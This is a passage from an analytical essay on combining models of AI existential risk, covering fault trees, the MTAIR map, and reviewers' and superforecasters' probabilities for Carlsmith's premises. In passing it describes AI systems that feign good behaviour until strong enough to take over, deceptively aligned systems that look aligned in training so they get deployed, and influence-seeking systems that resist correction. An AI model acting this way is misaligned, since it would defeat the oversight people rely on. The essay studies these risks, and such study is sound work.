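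For existential risk, the software compared 9,182 pairs of chains and judged that the conclusions conflicted in 82% of them. Causal premises accounted for 40.1% of the root conflicts, forecasts for 25.7%, and evaluative premises for 11.1%. Current facts accounted for only 19.0%, although they made up 38.6% of the premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. Judging which premises conflict is harder than extracting them, so the percentages are less reliable than that check might suggest. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of experts.

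The comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy is the most useful part for an analyst matching two models. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's dispute to three questions: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a population of good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to risks that allow no second chance. Four other conflicts derive from the first question. Carlsmith's table has no row for gradualness or recoverability, although both affect several of his rows.

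Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so of the root conflicts, but the true share may be higher. The software records a conflict only where it finds two claims about the same proposition, so a language model first has to determine whether one guest's "AGI" is the same thing as another guest's "superintelligence". If it matches them wrongly, a difference of definition will appear in the results as a disagreement about causes or forecasts.

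## Building one graph that holds both arguments

Once an analyst knows which variables match, she can try to draw one graph where each side can enter its own answers and see what follows. People have been trying to do this for AI risk for about ten years, starting with a method from nuclear safety engineering.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

A fault tree starts with the failure an engineer wants to prevent and works down through the events that could produce it. Logic gates connect the events. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does.

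Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by an AI much more intelligent than humans. They assumed that such a system would arise from a "seed AI" that designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. This process is known as takeoff. Their catastrophe requires six conditions:

- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
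- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, and the AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nobody, including other AIs, deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

All six conditions have to hold, so the overall probability is a product, as in Carlsmith's table. But the two lists can't be compared directly, because Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the assumption, that losing control of our own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe, while Carlsmith thinks disempowerment is 95% likely to be one.

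Barrett and Baum's most useful idea for merging models is a gate labelled "AND/OR?". Researchers disagreed about whether safe goals require measures built into the seed AI, measures taken during takeoff, or both. If either kind is enough, safety fails only when both fail, so the gate is an AND. If both kinds are necessary, safety fails when either fails, so the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version a probability, though they put no probabilities in the tree themselves. Suppose the built-in measures have a 30% chance of failing, the later measures have a 40% chance, and the two are independent. The AND gate gives a 12% chance of failure and the OR gate gives 58%. Someone who thinks the AND version is 75% likely to be right would get 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 58%, or 23.5%.

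This works well for people who agree about the parts and disagree about how they fit together, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the tree has the wrong parts.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in the same tree

A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the tree to represent a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI with bad values might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Goertzel thought this unlikely, because lies are hard to maintain and a weak AI would give itself away first. They also disagreed about how hard it is to teach an AI human values, and about whether an AI that started with bad values would keep them.

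| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% |

Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 100%, which gives a total of 51% on Bostrom's view and 10% on Goertzel's. The last column shows how likely Baum and colleagues think each of the two is to be right about each question. Weighting the two views by those judgments gives a total of 25%.

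The tree shows which part of the dispute matters. If we start with Bostrom's numbers and replace only the one for containment with Goertzel's, the total falls from 51% to 43%. Replacing only the number for teaching safe goals lowers it to 23%. The argument over whether a weak AI could hide its values affects the total less because containment also depends on other things, such as the speed of takeoff.

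Equal weights in every row give a total of 26%, while averaging the two totals, 51% and 10%, gives about 31%. The results differ because weighting the rows separately allows Bostrom to be right about one question and Goertzel about another. Averaging the totals amounts to assuming that one of them is right about all three.

A shared tree can also show why two people recommend opposite policies. Bostrom favored keeping a developing AI strictly confined, while Goertzel thought that contact with people would help it learn good values. Baum and colleagues point out that confinement could make containment more likely to succeed and safe goals less likely. As an invented example, suppose confinement cuts the chance of containment failure by a third and halves the chance that people succeed in giving the AI safe goals. The risk then falls from 51% to 36% on Bostrom's numbers but rises from 10% to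 nearly 12% on Goertzel's, so each man's recommendation would be right given his other beliefs.

The totals are not very reliable. Baum and colleagues inferred the probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings and offered them mainly as an illustration. They also thought it far from certain that anyone would build a seed AI, so they expected 25% to be an overestimate, possibly by several orders of magnitude. This undermines their remark that both men seem to regard the risk as major. If Goertzel thought a seed AI was only 5% likely, his total would be 0.5%.

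The dispute was also unusually easy to fit into the tree, because Bostrom and Goertzel both took superintelligence seriously and differed over what it would be like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and people to stay in control of it, would object to parts of the tree that come well before the three rows.

### MTAIR's map, from inputs to takeoff

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a broader map of the hypotheses behind disagreements about AI safety. It was an informal diagram with some explanation, and it couldn't be used for calculations. The MTAIR project set out to extend the map and make calculations possible. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, which began with a year's funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Manheim (2021) explains in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* that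 the team presented the map in a series of posts partly to get critics to say what was missing.

The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing and running decision models. Its diagrams can contain modules, which are boxes that open to show smaller graphs. A reader can view the whole argument as about a dozen boxes, or open one to see its individual claims.

Most of the map concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which the team defined as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. Many machines together could meet the definition. The team avoided "AGI" and "transformative AI" because they thought many people read disputed assumptions into those terms.

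The map begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. If the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, has much the same structure throughout, that might mean that intelligence depends on a simple algorithm and that small improvements to an AI near the human level will be easy. Neuroscientists can investigate whether the neocortex is uniform, but how much this tells us about AI is a separate question. The team kept the two questions separate by using a naive Bayes classifier, which combines clues according to how likely each would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

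For example, suppose the neocortex has an 80% chance of being uniform if improvements are easy and a 40% chance if they are hard, and that we start with even odds on whether they are easy. Learning that the neocortex is uniform raises the probability of easy improvements to 67%, and learning that it isn't lowers it to 25%. If neuroscientists are 70% sure that it is uniform, the probability of easy improvements is 0.7 × 67% + 0.3 × 25%, or 54%. A skeptic who accepts the neuroscience but disputes its relevance can replace the 80% and 40% with two equal numbers.

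The classifier is "naive" because it treats the clues as independent once we know whether improvements are easy. The map also counts the human genome's small size as a sign that the brain's design is simple. If a uniform neocortex and a small genome reflect the same simplicity, the classifier counts some of the evidence twice.

The **hardware** module estimates how much computing an AI project could buy each year by dividing the largest likely project budget by the cost of computing power. This estimate feeds into **paths to HLMI**, which covers seven routes, including current deep learning, simulated evolution and whole-brain emulation. A route succeeds when both its hardware and its software are ready, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. The team noticed that picking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to make the estimated arrival too early, while waiting for the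 last ingredient on each route tends to make it too late. They didn't know which bias was larger.

This module can also accommodate someone who distrusts causal stories, because it includes a separate estimate of the date of HLMI based on how often ambitious scientific projects succeed. In a rough illustration, the team counted nuclear energy and the internet as successes and a cure for cancer as a failure so far, which gives two successes in about 88 years of effort, or 2.3% a year. A user can give more weight to this kind of estimate and less to the seven routes. But this weighting affects only the date of HLMI, and a skeptic who relies on base rates probably wants to apply them to the catastrophe too.

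The **takeoff** modules estimate whether AI capability will jump suddenly, whether AI that improves AI will cause an intelligence explosion, how fast the economy will grow afterwards, and whether one project or many will have HLMI. Even if the user rules out an explosion, the modelled economy still shifts to a faster growth rate, which the team estimated mainly from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Those precedents alone suggested that the economy would double in days or weeks, compared with about 23 years at 3% annual growth. The team then adjusted the estimate for how easy it would be to improve AI further, and gave it a wide range.

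### From alignment to the two outcomes

The next part of the map covers whether HLMI will do what people want. One module is about *mesa-optimizers*, which are learned algorithms that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. Cottier's *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* gives the example of training an algorithm to find the shortest way out of a maze. If every door in the training mazes, including the exit, is red, the algorithm may become very good at finding red doors instead of exits. A worse possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well during training so that people will deploy it, then pursues some other goal.

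Safety research appears in two places on the map. Some research aims to align HLMI before it arrives. Other research aims to keep it *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it as problems appear. Correction is harder if progress is fast or the system hides its behavior. The team called its treatment of safety research approximate because it was still working out the means by which many of the research programs were supposed to reduce risk.

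Cottier, Eth and Sammy Martin describe the two main outcomes in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*. In the first, a project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and its interests are misaligned badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A "project" here includes the people who direct the AI, so this outcome covers cases where humans use an obedient system to take over the world. Carlsmith excluded such cases, so anyone comparing his 5% with a figure from this part of the map would have to remove them from that figure first.

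As an upper bound on the lead a project would need to take over, the team used the time it would take to reach more than half of the world's economic output, since by then it would have taken over without a fight. Suppose a project starts with 0.1% of the world economy and the rest of the economy stands still. It needs about ten doublings to overtake everyone else. A two-year lead is more than enough if the project doubles every month, but far too short if it doubles every year. Manipulation could allow a much smaller project to take over, as Hitler did in Germany without owning half the economy, so the team left the required lead very uncertain.

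The second outcome is gradual loss of control, in which AI systems gain influence little by little and nobody gains a decisive advantage. This outcome has three forms.

| Form | What happens | Needs misaligned AI? | Needs AI that seeks influence? | Needs a society dependent on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, until civilization goes irreversibly wrong | Yes | No | Probably |
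| Correlated automation failure | Many AI systems together take power from people | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Extreme Moloch | AI does what people ask, but competition between them destroys most of what they value | No | No | No |

The last of these doesn't require anyone to build a misaligned system, so it has no place in Carlsmith's chain. A merged model that includes it can therefore give a higher risk than Carlsmith's, even if both use the same numbers for everything they share.

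### Following the dispute about agents

MTAIR's map includes the long-running debate over whether advanced AI will be an agent that plans in pursuit of its own goals or something closer to a tool. The answer helps determine whether HLMI meets the conditions for instrumental convergence. A separate variable represents how strong instrumental convergence is in general. Thorstad's objection applies mostly to that variable, since he could agree that HLMI will be an agent and still doubt that it will seek power to a catastrophic degree.

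Both variables have arrows to *influence-seeking*, a tendency to gain more power to manipulate people as a means to other goals. So do deceptive alignment and a variable for analogies with organisms, companies and states, which seek influence to varying degrees. One arrow from influence-seeking leads toward takeover, because a system that seeks influence is more likely to use a decisive advantage if it gets one. Another leads to correction, because such a system is harder to catch. A third leads to correlated automation failure.

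A simplified path to takeover, with invented numbers, shows how much the dispute affects the final probability. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of seeking influence and a non-agent has a 5% chance. If the system seeks influence, the probability of takeover is 20%. If it doesn't, the probability is 1%, which covers people using an obedient system to take over.

| Probability that HLMI is an agent | Probability that it seeks influence | Probability of takeover |
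|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 0% | 5% | 2.0% |

Being certain that HLMI won't be an agent removes most of the risk of takeover, but not all. It has much less effect on two of the forms of gradual loss of control, which don't require any system to seek influence. It may even make them slightly more likely, since both assume that nobody has taken over first. This might trouble someone who is optimistic only because they expect AI to be a tool, and discovering it is a good reason to draw the graph.

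The module where this path starts was unfinished, and the team left it out of the series. The map shows that the question matters and where it leads, but not the arguments that should move someone from 80% to 10%.

### When a skeptic would delete a module

MTAIR's main method is to turn a dispute into a variable. For example, it includes a variable for whether HLMI will be an agent, and each user can enter a probability without the model having to settle the question. This accommodates both sides as long as both think the question makes sense and the choice of answers is fair. A skeptic who thinks an intelligence explosion is possible but very unlikely can enter 1% and still use the rest of the model.

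It works less well for someone who rejects the question. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale. The team represented this view with a variable for whether minds can be compared by the generality of their intelligence. A "no" on that variable leads to a "yes" on another, which is whether intelligence has a practical upper limit not far above the human level. This is reasonable for predicting takeoff, since either claim would rule out an intelligence explosion. But it misrepresents Chollet's view, because he denies that there is a single scale on which intelligence could have such a limit.

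Entering a low probability also commits a skeptic to changing her mind if the evidence supports the hypothesis. If she enters 1% and researchers then observe something ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, her probability should rise to about 9%. Someone who thought the concept was confused would instead say that the observation had been misdescribed, and would see no reason to change her mind.

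The problem is greater when the skeptic wants to replace a module. In MTAIR's takeoff modules, greater AI capability leads to faster economic growth, without a separate variable for how quickly organizations adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption largely determines how fast that growth is. They could enter a very low growth rate, but the map still could not represent what speeds adoption up or slows it down. Deleting the takeoff modules would be worse, because other parts of the map use their results to estimate how easily people can correct a misaligned system, how large a lead one project might gain and how dependent society becomes on AI.

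One way around this is to add a switch, a variable for whether a module is the right way to think about its subject. Suppose the risk is 20% if the module is right, and a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. The module then contributes 2 percentage points to her total. For the other 90%, she needs a risk estimate from her own model. If that estimate is 3%, mostly from misuse, the total is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3%, or 4.7%. If nobody builds her model, an analyst may leave that part at zero and report 2%, which is lower than either model's estimate. The switch therefore gives a reliable total only if the alternative model is also good, and MTAIR's map contains much more detail about how AI could go wrong than about how a world of slow adoption would work.

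The team knew that users might distrust the map as a whole, so they planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as whether the model's structure is right and whether anyone can forecast this far ahead. These would reduce confidence in the map's conclusions but wouldn't supply a skeptic's alternative conclusions.

### Arrows that inform without causing

An arrow on MTAIR's map means that information about one variable helps to estimate another. Sometimes the first variable causes the second, but not always. For instance, an arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date would suggest that few remain. In reality, the number of breakthroughs affects the date.

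This makes it easier to merge models, because people who disagree about what causes what can sometimes still share a graph. In the small network from the first section, the difficulty of alignment affected the chance of a warning incident. The same beliefs fit a graph with that arrow reversed. In the reversed graph, an incident has a 30% chance of happening, and alignment has an 80% chance of being hard if one happens and about 23% if none does. The overall chance that alignment is hard is still 40%, and both graphs give the same probabilities once we know whether an incident happened.

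The two directions of the arrow lead to different conclusions about what to do. Someone who read the reversed arrow as causal would conclude that preventing incidents lowers the chance that alignment is hard from 40% to 23%, but prevention would only remove a source of evidence. MTAIR's arrow from dates to breakthroughs has the same problem. If a government moratorium delays HLMI by ten years and an analyst enters the later date, the map's estimate of how many breakthroughs researchers need will rise, even though a moratorium can't change that number.

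This matters because the team wanted the map to support decisions, such as whether to invest in a particular alignment strategy. Before simulating a policy, somebody would have to establish which arrows represent causes and redraw or cut the others. That would bring back the disagreements about causes that the map allowed people to set aside.

The map also can't contain loops. AI that falls short of HLMI could speed up economic growth, which would pay for more hardware and better AI, but the team left this feedback out. They acknowledged that the model handles such loops badly.

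### What MTAIR finished

The qualitative map was largely complete by the end of the series, apart from gaps such as the module on agents. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes the map and an initial software version that can take probability estimates. In a discussion of the posts, a team member said they had built a dashboard where users could enter their own numbers and see the results change.

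The team planned to ask experts for probabilities or ranges for the whole map, then run the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Users would choose which experts to include and how to weight them. By the end of the series, the team had only got as far as trying out card sorting, and they thought the map might be more valuable than any numbers they put into it.

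*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes the logic of its map as more black-and-white than is justified. The map leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds where some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. Both omissions matter to skeptics, because recovery and defense by aligned AI are two of the main reasons people give for optimism. A skeptic could enter her honest estimate for every variable on the map and still get a risk figure she thought too high.

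The project continued into 2023 with a numerical model, but it extends Carlsmith's chain and does not put numbers on the whole map. It is unclear whether anyone is still developing the original map. Manheim's index listed the same eight posts in December 2025 as at the end of the original series, and by May 2024 Martin was describing himself as formerly of the project. Meyer's AMTAIR took up the idea of automating the work in 2025.

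The approach has not become standard elsewhere either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about the subject's technical foundations, finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk still usually handle uncertainty and disagreement through discussion or a set of scenarios, without explicit probabilities.

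## Getting numbers from people who reject the steps

The MTAIR team wanted experts to assign probabilities across its whole map, but this never happened. Open Philanthropy had more success with Carlsmith's much smaller model. It sent a draft of his report to outside reviewers and asked them to fill in a form with a probability for each of the six premises. Several who did so disliked the premises, so their answers show how people respond when they have to put a number on a step they wouldn't have chosen.

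### Twelve reviewers and one form

Carlsmith first posted the answers on 16 December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. The reviewers include academic philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2). An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

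In the table below, columns 1 to 6 give each reviewer's probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. "Product" is those probabilities multiplied together, and "Stated" is the reviewer's stated overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
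| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | blank | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.0005% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | blank | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
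| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | merged | 95% | merged | merged | 95% | 77% | >77% |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest, mostly because of Thorstad's answers to premises 3 and 5. If we replace those answers with Carlsmith's 40% for each, Thorstad's total rises to 0.7%, close to Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's.

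Some of the differences within columns are smaller than they look. Aschenbrenner gave premise 4 (a trillion dollars of damage) 65% and premise 5 (disempowerment) 20%. Anonymous 1, an engineer, gave them 10% and 90%. Multiplying each pair gives the probability that humanity is disempowered if alignment is hard, which is 13% for Aschenbrenner and 9% for Anonymous 1. They split the probability differently between the two premises, perhaps because they had different kinds of damage in mind.

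The form also listed Carlsmith's own figures. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted three of them and wrote next to one that it seemed right. Four of the twelve reviewers gave premise 2 exactly Carlsmith's 80%. That could be a coincidence, since 80% is a round number, but reviewers with no strong opinion about a premise may have borrowed his figure. Rohin Shah filled in the premises for the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and still gave similar ones, so borrowing can't explain all the agreement.

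### How reviewers departed from the form

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked from the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. He gave 85% for APS systems being possible, 95% for alignment being hard and 95% for catastrophe after that, which multiply to 77%. He favored merging the later steps because he thought very few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he didn't expect the world to reach premise 4 and pause there. He also replaced "APS system" with his own broader idea of a dangerous system. When he later put quick numbers on all six premises, they multiplied to 69%, and he thought both totals were too low.

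Wallace gave no probability for premise 6, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. His first five answers multiply to 1.7% and his stated overall estimate was 2%, so leaving premise 6 blank had the same effect as answering nearly 100%. Someone who reads only the final column can't tell whether he was sure of the premise or didn't answer.

Anonymous 2 left premise 3 blank, but this barely affects the total because the reviewer's answers to premises 5 and 6 are so low. The answer to premise 6 is odd because it implies that permanent disempowerment of humanity would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe, and the published summary marks it as a possible misreading of the question. Replacing that answer with Carlsmith's 95% raises the upper limit on the reviewer's total from 0.0005% to about 0.5%.

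Kokotajlo filled in every cell but gave an overall figure of 65%, although his answers multiply to 44%. The form covered scenarios in which all six premises hold, so by the chain rule the two figures should match. He gave premise 1 a probability of 77%, so his other five answers would have to average about 97% for the product to reach 65%. He wrote under the posted reviews that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, partly because he distrusted multiplying so many stages.

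Aschenbrenner answered every question but changed the meaning of some. His 40% for premise 3 was mostly for systems that are "subtly misaligned", which he didn't find very frightening. For premise 5 he mostly counted only disempowerment that would be catastrophic, but he then gave just 50% to premise 6, which asks whether disempowerment is catastrophic. He may therefore have counted some of his optimism twice. If he had counted only catastrophic cases in premise 5, premise 6 should have been 100% and his total about 1%. He acknowledged that his views fitted the last steps of the framework less well.

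In his answers to the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel said he would rather skip premise 4 and estimate disempowerment directly. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or the collapse of a valuable company, and some of these would worry him far more than others. He still gave premise 4 a 50% chance, which looks as reliable in the published table as an answer from someone who thought the question was good.

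### The multiple stage fallacy

Kokotajlo and Soares both drew on an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Yudkowsky called it the "multiple-stage fallacy" to list the stages on the way to an outcome, multiply their probabilities and conclude that the outcome is very unlikely. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%. By the time Trump had survived four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

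Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake is failing to imagine the earlier stages properly. People who merely suppose that Trump has won four rounds tend to keep their old picture of him, whereas watching him win would have taught them that he was a stronger candidate than they thought. People also forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100% because these sound arrogant, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

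Soares applied this to Carlsmith's estimate. A reviewer who wants to sound reasonably uncertain and gives each step about 50% will arrive at 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the steps are about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a result of the number of steps. His remedy was to write out the steps that survival requires as well, which changes the structure of the model.

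No one disputes that multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if they are conditional and the steps are necessary. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chances of cryonics Yudkowsky had called an egregious case of the fallacy, replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. His request was fair because Yudkowsky had picked Silver's forecast after it had started to fail. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

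Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and a person who refuses to break the claim into parts may not notice how tiny. He made the same point in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought that a hidden factor linking several premises should become its own premise. Neel Nanda asked for something similar in a review, a separate variable for warning incidents. Carlsmith's candidates included a sudden takeoff and perhaps general incompetence in how society responds, but he doubted that the date when APS systems arrive has much to do with how hard they are to align.

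The reviews are a small test of the objection. If people gave every step about 50%, going from three steps to six would divide their totals by eight, from about 12.5% to 1.6%. Soares's total fell only from 77% to 69%, and Carlsmith's stayed at around 5%. The other reviewers' six-step products range from 0.00002% to 44%, so six steps don't necessarily lead to a total near 1.6%.

A milder version of the objection has better support. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to only 0.4%, and said he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought that multiplying so many steps might have biased him downward even if the argument really does have many steps, and Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to that. Kokotajlo and Soares also believed the probability was higher than the product of their answers. All three gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but they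 don't show whether the product or the intuitive estimate was wrong.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out the opposite mistake. An author who lists seven independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest 10% gets a 52% chance of disaster. A merged model that keeps adding routes to satisfy worried contributors can overestimate the risk this way, even if each addition looks cautious.

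### What 21 superforecasters said

The company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to review Carlsmith's report using nearly the same form. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) presents the results. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, where others also added forecasts. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

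| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% | |

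The superforecasters put the first three premises together at 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They expected powerful agents and trouble aligning them, so it is wrong to describe them as skeptical about AI progress. Their lower total comes entirely from the last three premises, which multiply to 0.5% for them and about 25% for Carlsmith.

Their median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% median they stated for the total. A product of group medians can differ from the group's median total even if every member is consistent, so the gap doesn't prove the multiple stage fallacy. An example with three invented forecasters and two premises is enough to show how such a gap can arise.

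| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The medians multiply to 1%, but the median total is 9%. If C had answered 90% to both, the medians would multiply to 81% and the median total would still be 9%, so the product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median total. To find out whether individual superforecasters were inconsistent, an analyst would have to multiply each person's answers and compare the result with that person's total. The form described the multiple stage fallacy and asked them to make this comparison, saying whether their product differed much from the figure they would have given directly and in which direction.

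In answer to two additional questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, although this covers an extra 130 years. They also thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Carlsmith notes that this is possible because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure the difference justified so large a gap.

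Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. He had read the superforecasters' written arguments, and most hadn't moved him. Without persuasive arguments, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers, particularly on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is. And he regarded premise 6 as largely an ethical question, which skill at forecasting doesn't especially qualify someone to answer. That view is reasonable, but the disagreement over premise 6 accounts for little of the gap. Using Carlsmith's 95% for that premise raises the product of the superforecasters' probabilities only to 0.5%.

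He did think he should move his estimate somewhat toward the superforecasters'. If higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried, though not by much, since he would have expected lower numbers. He also allowed that their advantage might lie in how they weigh considerations, which might not show in their written arguments.

### Answering from inside a world one doesn't expect

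The reviewers' form used bets to explain its probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win a prize if a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than win the same prize if the event happens. For conditional probabilities, the bet is usually void if the condition fails. Someone who gives premise 5 a 40% chance would pay up to $40 for a ticket that returns $100 if the first four premises are true and disempowerment follows, nothing if they are true and it doesn't, and the purchase price if any of the four is false.

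People can give a conditional probability even if they think the condition is very unlikely, but they have little reason to think hard about it. Thorstad's first three answers multiply to 0.015%, so a bet on premise 4 that depended on the first three would have had a 99.985% chance of being refunded. If someone gives the condition a probability of exactly zero, the conditional probability is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero, so no answer is right or wrong.

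The larger difficulty is that people must answer a conditional question using the beliefs they would hold if the condition came true. Suppose a skeptic is 99% sure of her own theory, under which there is a 0.01% chance that alignment is hard, and allows a 1% chance that a rival theory is right, under which the chance is 50%. Her overall probability that alignment is hard is then about 0.5%. But if alignment did turn out to be hard, she should become 98% sure of the rival theory, because her own theory had practically ruled that outcome out.

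The next question for her is how likely disempowerment is if alignment is hard. The probability is 0.5% under her theory and 40% under the rival theory. If she answers from her usual point of view, she will say 0.5%, and multiplying the two steps will give 0.0025%. If she first imagines being proved wrong, she should say 39%, and the product will be 0.2%, about 80 times as much.

A skeptic who gives a run of very low answers may not have supposed that the earlier premises were true, or she may have separate reasons for each answer. The summary of Thorstad's review lists doubts about permanent disempowerment alongside the doubts about instrumental convergence, so the 0.5% for premise 5 may be what Thorstad meant. An interviewer can find out which explanation is right by asking, "Suppose you learned tomorrow that premise 3 was true. What would you think you had been wrong about?"

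If the skeptic thinks the condition is confused, the bet doesn't work, because nobody can say when to give the refund. Garfinkel wasn't sure what would count as disempowerment. He asked whether it would include the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where emulated human brains run the economy, and could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith thought it depended on whether the emulations count as human and on how deliberately people had handed over power. A single number from Garfinkel mixes his uncertainty about the future with his uncertainty about what the question means. One of the superforecasters handled a similar problem well by giving two forecasts, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith then averaged them for the spreadsheet, although the separate forecasts were more useful.

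### What to do about a missing answer

An analyst can press a reluctant reviewer for a number anyway. This keeps everyone in the same table, and sometimes people find they have more of an opinion than they thought. But a person with no real view will tend to copy the number on the form or pick something in the middle, and a person with a firm view may answer as if that view were correct, like the skeptic above. Copying or picking the middle can raise a skeptic's total, while answering from a firm view lowers it, so the analyst can't correct for the bias without knowing which the reviewer did.

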